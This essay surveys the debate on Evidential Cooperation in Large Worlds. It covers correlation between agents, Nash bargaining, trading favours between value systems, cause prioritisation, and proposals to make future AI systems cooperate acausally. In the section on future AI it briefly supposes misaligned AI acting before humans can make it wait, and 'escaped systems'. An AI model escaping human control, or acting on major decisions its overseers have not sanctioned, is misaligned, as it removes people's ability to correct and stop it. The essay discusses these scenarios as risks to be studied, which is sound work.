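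A higher multiplier makes cooperation worthwhile at a lower *q*. If cooperating produced $30 instead of $3, *q* could be as low as about a fortieth of *r*. So if DiGiovanni is right, ECL might still recommend favours that sacrifice very little of what we value and that other agents want very much. If *q* is zero, it wouldn't recommend even those. You might still think of your choice as one that all your like-minded counterparts are making with you, but you would all be working for the values you already had.

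Buhler's other main argument, that correlation is fragile, is weaker here. He suggests that Alice's mood, or who happens to bring a fact to her attention, could change her beliefs so much that a barely different version of her no longer correlates with her. But this lowers *r* as well as *q*, and the result depends on their ratio. The argument from common origins does lower the ratio, and I know of no good reply to it in the FAQ beyond the hope that good reasoning converges.

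### Choosing one compromise

Even when the partners are known, many compromises are possible. Oesterheld recommends that they all maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions, but this leaves the weights open. Equal weights are not clearly fair, because utility functions have no common unit. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by ten doesn't change its preferences, but it makes them count ten times as much in the sum. You could first rescale everyone's utilities to a common range, but there are several ways to do this, and in his 2023 paper on bargaining, Treutlein argues against letting that choice settle the compromise implicitly.

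He suggests that the Nash bargaining solution could serve as a Schelling point. The solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without an agreement. Multiplying one party's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the solution stays the same.

Suppose two civilisations can divide $12 worth of value however they like, and each would have $1 without an agreement. The Nash bargaining solution gives them $6 each, because gains of $5 and $5 have a larger product than the gains from any other split. A civilisation gets more if it would have more without an agreement. If the first would have $3 instead of $1, the solution gives it $7 and the other $5, a gain of $4 each.

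Treutlein also proves that the Nash solution is a dependency equilibrium, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. Roughly, this means that no party could expect a better outcome by choosing differently, given how the choices depend on each other. The outcome is therefore stable if the right correlations exist, which is also the point in dispute with Buhler and DiGiovanni.

### Agents with different options

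The Nash solution needs a default, and agents who can't talk may disagree about what the default is. In an example from the FAQ, another agent can pay $1 so that we receive $10, and we can send that agent any sum we like. It's unclear which sum would make the other agent most likely to pay.

Now suppose that the other agent can also keep its dollar and give us $1 at no cost to itself. We might assume that it makes this free gift when it isn't cooperating, while it regards ignoring us as the default. We would then put our fallback at $1 and it would put our fallback at nothing, so the two sides would calculate different bargains. Real civilisations differ far more than this in what they can do. Chi and Aldred know of unpublished work arguing that the problem is severe enough to make ECL irrelevant.

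Their best guess is that it isn't, because very different agents could all take the same abstract step of committing to do their best, from now on, for the combined values of the agents they do ECL with. Chi and Aldred are optimistic that many agents would think of this commitment, that agents can make it, and that all of them are in a reasonably similar situation when they decide whether to. The agents' concrete options would then no longer have to match. The proposer seems to have had something similar in mind when they said that superrationalists' goals correlate even where their acts differ.

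A commenter under the FAQ calls this "a huge crux" and isn't convinced, because intending to help a broad range of values is different from making your future self do it. If he later chooses an act that is much better for those other values than for his own, he thinks it more plausible that he has simply made a decision in that situation than that he has made it true that he was committed all along. His choice would then be evidence only about agents who make similar decisions in similar situations, so the differences between the agents' options would matter after all.

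You could try to bind yourself by cruder means, such as spending your time in communities with other values. The commenter would be very wary of changing their values irreversibly because of such a complicated argument. Unlike an ideal agent, humans can't commit on the condition that they revert if the argument turns out to be confused. A more specific method also makes your situation more unusual, so fewer agents are making the same decision.

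This is a serious objection for individual people, who often break their resolutions. It has less force against an agent that can inspect and rewrite its own goals. But even an agent bound to serve the combined values would still need to know what they are.

### What the partners might want

The commenter who compared ECL with acausal normalcy concludes from the idea of one optimal compromise that your own values should influence your actions only very slightly, since they are one sample among countless others. In the commenter's view, the distribution of values and resources around the universe should guide you instead, along with what you are in a good position to provide.

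Dawn Drescher's own approach, in *My current practical ethics*, is much more down to earth. She wants principles that win cooperation, or at least avoid overwhelming opposition, and that people can apply quickly and live by for a lifetime. She finds that the best way to identify them is to chat with friends and generalise from their intuitions. She also treats non-consequentialist moral theories as generalisations from their authors' intuitions. Talking to friends is a sensible way to find a compromise with the people around you, but their intuitions are obviously not an ideal guide to what aliens want. Buhler's argument about common origins also applies to the whole of human ethics.

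The acausal normalcy commenter tries to get further by considering power. A powerless being will gladly cooperate to avoid being crushed, while an all-powerful being that knew it had no equal would probably have no interest in cooperating. Most beings are somewhere in between and unsure of their rank, which makes even the strong ones more willing to cooperate. The commenter doesn't expect this uncertainty to cancel the advantage of power completely, and so is inclined to give powerful beings more weight, though a bit less than in proportion to their power. Many people would hesitate to call the result ethics. It fits the bargaining example, in which a better fallback earned a larger share, better than it fits the impartial weighting that Oesterheld recommends.

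The commenter counts superintelligences, expansionist aliens and our ancestors, on whom our existence depended, among the powerful. What cooperating with our ancestors requires depends on why they held their norms. If they valued monogamy because it limited the spread of disease, we can drop it now that we have tests, condoms and treatments and still cooperate with them. If they valued it for its own sake, we might have to uphold it, or at least weigh it against the interests of less powerful people alive today. The commenter finds this uncomfortable but may accept it.

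The commenter doesn't consider one way out, which is that we already know a good deal about what our ancestors did. By the FAQ's point about knowledge, following their norms can hardly be evidence that they treated us better, unless we are updateless. This problem doesn't arise with distant agents we know nothing about.

Reducing suffering is the most promising candidate for a shared value. After reading many encyclopedia articles on moral philosophies, the commenter had the impression that none of them disfavors reducing suffering, except in special cases such as retribution, while every other norm was either very specific or unwelcome to somebody. This sample again includes only human views. The commenter also argues that any being much smaller than its surroundings probably has to learn, so learning from reward and punishment may be very common in the universe, and with it an interest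 in more happiness and less suffering.

That would make reducing suffering safe to offer, since few partners would object. But the offer's value depends on how much they want it, and an alien that merely doesn't object gives us little in return.

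## Applying the compromise to causes and to the values of future AI

Nobody can write down the full compromise and maximise it, so a person who accepts ECL needs rules she can follow without knowing what aliens want. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, Lukas Gloor describes two ways to cooperate. One is to follow her comparative advantage and work on whichever of the partners' aims she is unusually well placed to advance, even if it isn't one of her own. The other is to work on convergent interests, which many value systems support although they may be nobody's top priority.

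Gloor would start with the value systems we know on Earth, because our world probably resembles some other worlds, just as a television channel picked at random probably resembles some other channels. The partners needn't be the people who hold these values here, since the gains are supposed to come from distant agents. Participants help whomever they can help most, without counting on repayment from those they help, and expect that whoever can help them most will do the same.

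### Two people and two projects

Here is an invented example. Ana is a virologist who cares only about farm animals, and Ben is a food scientist who cares only about preventing pandemics. A year of their work would produce this much value:

| | Replacing factory farming | Preventing pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 for Ana's values | 10 for Ben's values |
| Ben | 10 for Ana's values | 4 for Ben's values |

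Each value system gains 4 if Ana and Ben work on their own causes, and 10 if they swap. Two people on the same planet could make a deal, but under ECL Ana is thinking of distant people in Ben's position who will never hear from her.

As before, *r* is how much Ana's choice raises the probability that a like-minded agent chooses the same, and *q* is the same increase for an agent in Ben's position. Suppose there are equal numbers of both. Ana's values lose 4 for each like-minded agent who switches and gain 10 for each agent like Ben who switches. She should switch if 10*q* is more than 4*r*, that is, if *q* is more than 0.4*r*.

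Suppose that either of them could also work on a shared project, disease control in poultry farms, which produces 3 for each value system. Ana's values lose only 1 when a like-minded agent switches to this project and gain 3 when an agent like Ben does, so the project benefits her values only if *q* is more than a third of *r*. If *q* equals *r*, she gains three times as much from the swap as from the shared project. But if *q* is zero, she loses everything she would have achieved if she takes part in the swap, and a quarter of it if she works on the shared project.

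### Gloor's rules of thumb

Gloor draws the same contrast in *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*. He expects comparative advantage to offer especially large gains, but thinks it is harder to go badly wrong with shared priorities that also benefit your own values. His simplest rule is to help other cooperators' value systems considerably when you give up little by doing so, and not to hurt them for a comparatively small gain. This is good advice even for someone who rejects ECL.

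He also sketches a more ambitious procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. List the value systems found on Earth, and weight them by how many people who take ECL seriously hold them and how influential those people are. Then even out the weights to correct for accidents of history, perhaps using surveys of moral intuitions.
2. Ask the supporters of each value system which projects they want most. If you don't know a value system well, let chance decide whether you spend time on it, with higher odds for more common ones.
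3. Drop projects that mainly undo other people's work, and change the rest so that they help more value systems or harm fewer. Give extra weight to any value system that loses a lot from these changes.
4. Choose the project for which you have the clearest advantage over other people interested in ECL. Comparing yourself with unknown aliens would be hopeless.
5. Keep looking for cheap favours, for instance by spending an hour each month on a randomly chosen value system.

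The main danger is what Gloor calls "superrationalizing", where you think you are following one rule but another guides your behaviour. Suppose your values are popular, and you decide that everyone may as well reason crudely and support whatever most people want. You reached that conclusion because it suits popular values, so you can't expect people with unusual values to reach it too, and they may adopt a rule that suits them instead.

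People with unusual values can make the opposite mistake of joining the popular project and expecting other cooperators to find and help rare value systems like theirs. If they never looked for a rare value system to help, they have little reason to expect that others will. Gloor presents the procedure as an exercise in what would follow from ECL, and is not convinced that the idea has strong practical implications.

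### Which causes would change

Finnveden, in *Implications of ECL*, addresses people with "universe-wide values", who would care mostly about their impact on distant worlds if they could have a large enough impact there. He thinks the most important division among such humans is between upside-focused people, who mainly want to bring about very good futures, and downside-focused people, who mainly want to prevent very bad ones. He recommends that people in both groups take high-leverage opportunities to help each other, choose their work a bit more by comparative advantage and a bit less by values, and avoid gains that would considerably harm the other side.

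How far they should go depends again on *q* and *r*. The argument for ECL is nearly the same for both sides, which suggests that your choice is similar evidence about what people on each side will do. But the correlation may partly depend on shared values. Finnveden guesses that *q* is at least 10% of *r*, so each side should give the other's values at least 10% of the weight it gives its own. At exactly 10%, Ana should stay in her own field but still do Ben a favour if he gains more than ten times what she loses.

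He also thinks people should put less effort into fighting over whose values control the future and more into things both sides want. He agrees with this argument in principle but doubts that it matters much in practice, because contests such as the one between the US and China are not mainly about universe-wide values.

ECL might raise the priority of reducing suffering. Some people think a good future has to get many specifically human things right, whereas suffering is bad wherever it occurs. In Finnveden's illustration, if ten times as many agents share your concern about suffering as share your idea of a good future, and you correlate half as strongly with the first group as with the second, ECL multiplies the value of work on suffering by five relative to work on good futures. He says he has thought less about this implication than about the others.

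Preventing human extinction from causes other than AI becomes slightly less important, because aliens might use some of the space we leave empty. Finnveden once estimated that the space only we could reach is about a third as large as the space we could reach before anyone else. He also supposes a one in three chance that intelligence never evolves on Earth again. On these figures, we should expect about a tenth of the space we could reach first to stay empty if we died out. Someone who went from caring nothing about aliens to valuing their aims as much as her own should therefore cut the value of preventing extinction by at most a factor of ten. Finnveden doubts that ECL would cut it by even half, since he would be surprised if a random alien's values deserved more than half the weight of ours.

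Buhler would not change these priorities. He lists three conditions for ECL to change what a person works on: she must have correlated agents with different values, be able to find out what those values are and how common they are, and know what to do about it. Until someone shows that she can find out these agents' values, he thinks she should assume that the best way to serve the compromise is to do what she would have done anyway. Otherwise she is more likely to be a "sucker" who gives up her own aims and gets nothing back.

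This argument is strong against making large sacrifices for imagined aliens, but weaker against cooperation between human value systems. Buhler argues that correlated agents probably have a common origin. But people with very similar backgrounds can have different values, and Gloor notes that effective altruists who agree about decision theory sometimes disagree strongly about values. If the agents most like Ana include many with values like Ben's, she knows something about what her partners want. She still doesn't know how many there are or how strongly they correlate with her, as Buhler would point out, so she has reason to prefer shared projects and favours that take little effort to a change of career. Buhler has since said his thinking has evolved.

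### Making future AI cooperate

*A think tank to investigate the game theory of ethics* expects research on ECL to inform altruistic priorities above all, but also to be useful wherever agents have trouble communicating, for example between mass movements, anonymous donors or camps of voters. The link to AI is more indirect. The author suggests that many kinds of AI might converge on ECL as a goal, but doesn't think anyone should now put this research ahead of more direct AI safety work.

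Chi and Aldred give AI a much bigger role. In their FAQ, *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, they follow Finnveden in concluding that people should try hard to make powerful AI systems from Earth engage in ECL, whether or not those systems are aligned with the values their makers intended.

Finnveden gives two reasons to care how a misaligned AI treats aliens. First, such an AI might treat humans better, perhaps leaving us a solar system instead of killing us, if some distant agents particularly want civilisations like ours to survive. Second, it might trade with distant civilisations and avoid conflicts with them. We might care about those civilisations for their own sake, and if ECL works, our efforts on their behalf are also evidence that others make their AIs considerate towards our values.

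Chi and Aldred argue that by trying to make AI cooperative, we join the civilisations that genuinely try to cooperate, so we aren't leaving ECL to the future. Some of these civilisations will fail, but roughly speaking, all of them benefit from those that succeed. The attempt has to be sincere, because if we make only a superficial effort, that is evidence that civilisations like ours do the same.

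They think the work may be urgent because we could lose the chance to do it later. We might build a misaligned AI. The people in charge of an obedient AI might not want it to consider ECL. Or we might give an AI our values but fail to prevent it from making serious mistakes when it starts to reason about such an unfamiliar subject. We may also need to commit to ECL early, in case our acausal influence shrinks as we learn more.

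This case for urgency is less plausible if future people and AIs will all reach the same conclusions about decision theory whatever we do now. But Chi and Aldred's argument that we have correlated partners at all relied on good reasoning tending to converge. Both can be true, since enough agents elsewhere might converge while our own AI goes wrong. Still, the more confident you are that reasoning converges, the less urgent it is to steer AI towards ECL. The suggestion that many kinds of AI would adopt ECL on their own, if true, also makes steering less urgent.

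The work also carries risks. Chi and Aldred acknowledge that it might reduce the chance of aligning AI successfully. Finnveden worries that early AI systems could rush into unwise commitments or learn too much too soon, since a follower of EDT can't influence what she already knows. He suggests that it might be good to keep early systems from thinking about these topics until they and we are more competent. This is in tension with Chi and Aldred's idea of committing early.

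A commenter under the FAQ on LessWrong objects to giving AI a decision theory that recommends ECL, because decision theory has too many open problems and the commenter doubts that humans will solve them in time. They would rather make AI philosophically competent and let it settle decision theory before it makes any highly consequential decisions. This plan seems better as long as humans can make the AI wait, but it offers less protection against a misaligned AI that acts before it has settled decision theory.

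Chi agrees with much of this, and says she hasn't fully committed to the agenda partly for lack of exciting ideas for interventions. Her suggestions are mostly modest. Researchers could use benchmarks to track how AI systems reason about decision theory as they become more capable, and check whether training biases their views. Developers could try to give AI values with diminishing returns, so that even a misaligned system would lose little by sharing resources. She also finds it plausible that civilisations should insure each other, with those that succeed at alignment partly serving the values of those that fail. She is unsure whether people would have to commit to this before they know which group they are in.

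Forethought's *Project Ideas* includes related work on making AI better at dealing with others, such as finding a cooperative solution while humans still have a chance against escaped systems. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* adds that some morally good properties may be about as easy to train into AI as obedience. If so, this work could still be useful where alignment fails, but nobody has shown that training these properties is that easy.

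### Paying for what everyone values

*Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), from the research group Forethought, offers a different reason to encourage ECL. It is about things that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Imagine a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each values simulations of herself a thousand times as much as "consensium", a name for something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. If they decide separately, each uses her whole galaxy for simulations. If they all switch to consensium, each gets a million galaxies' worth of something she values a thousandth as much, so she is a thousand times better off.

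However, each would do even better if the others switched and she didn't. Governments usually solve this problem with taxes. ECL removes the temptation, because a person who keeps her galaxy for simulations should expect correlated agents to keep theirs. It would even work on a dictator who owned every galaxy within reach. The dictator would have nobody nearby to make a deal with, but the dictator's choices would still be correlated with those of agents elsewhere.

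The gain depends on how many correlated agents share your consensus values compared with how many share your idiosyncratic ones, weighted by how strongly each agent correlates with you. Suppose nobody else values your simulations, and 200,000 agents who value consensium each become 1% more likely to spend a dollar on it if you do. Your dollar then leads to another $2,000 of spending on consensium in expectation. If you value a dollar spent on consensium a thousandth as much as a dollar spent on simulations, that is worth $2 of simulations to you.

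This partly avoids Buhler's objection, because you only need other agents to share something you already value a little, and don't have to guess at alien values you don't share. It also helps with a problem central to DiGiovanni's critique, that correlation may follow values, because very few agents anywhere share a purely selfish goal. Forethought's authors disagree about how strongly decision-making correlates with idiosyncratic values, and therefore about how large the gain is. The argument helps Ana much less, because she wants nothing for herself and distant agents who share her concern for animals are already doing what she wants.

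The argument also assumes that people respond to the discount. Forethought observes that people today tend to give a fixed share of their money to good causes, however much good a dollar does. If future people do the same, making consensium cheaper won't persuade them to spend more on it. They might also agree on something worthless or bad, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers. And shared values could give others something to threaten, which would be especially bad for people who mainly want to prevent suffering.

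### How much is ECL worth?

Three people have given numerical estimates of ECL's importance, all of them guesses. Finnveden estimates in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* that ECL makes it 1.5 to 10 times as important to benefit other value systems, for example by making misaligned AI behave better towards distant civilisations.

His model compares helping a random civilisation with helping our own values. In a simplified version, a fraction *f* of civilisations share our values completely and the rest not at all. Without ECL, a benefit to a random civilisation is worth *f* times as much to us as the same benefit to our own values. With ECL it is worth *f* + (1 − *f*)*q*/*r*, because our choice is also evidence that civilisations with other values will help random civilisations, sometimes including ones that share our values. Dividing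 the second figure by the first gives the multiplier:

1 + ((1 − *f*)/*f*) × (*q*/*r*).

Finnveden puts *f* at about 18% and *q*/*r* at a third, although he feels "pretty clueless" about that ratio. The multiplier is then about 2.5, and the weight on a random civilisation's values rises from 18% to 45% of the weight on ours. If *q* is only a tenth of *r*, the multiplier falls to 1.5, the bottom of his range. If *f* is 1% and *q*/*r* is still a third, the multiplier rises to 34 because the starting weight is so low, but the final weight is only 34%.

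In support of *q*/*r*, Finnveden refers to a blog post that argues for acting as if you correlate with agents who aren't exact copies of you. A reader points out that those agents could still share your values, so the post gives no reason to think that *q* is large compared with *r*.

The other two estimates appear in the FAQ. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, estimates that an angel who told us everything we need to know about ECL and how to implement it would be 5–10% as valuable as one who did the same for alignment. He had guessed that building the kind of AI that ECL recommends might be 20% as good as building an aligned one and 20% as tractable, which multiplies to 4%, and that ECL could add value in other ways. He later said that both 20% figures seemed too low, but the FAQ gives no new total. If both were 40%, the product alone would be 16%.

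Oesterheld estimates that acting on ECL benefits his values as much as a 1.5- to 5-fold increase in both his own resources and those of agents who share his values and over whom he has strong acausal influence.

These numbers can't be ranked without further assumptions. Finnveden's figure multiplies the value of one kind of project, so the result depends on how valuable that project was before. If it was worth 1% as much as alignment work, multiplying by ten brings it to 10%, but if it was worth 0.01%, the result is only 0.1%. Oesterheld's figure covers all the ways he might act on ECL, and how much it matters depends on how much good extra resources would do. Someone who has already funded her best projects might do little more good with five times as much money.
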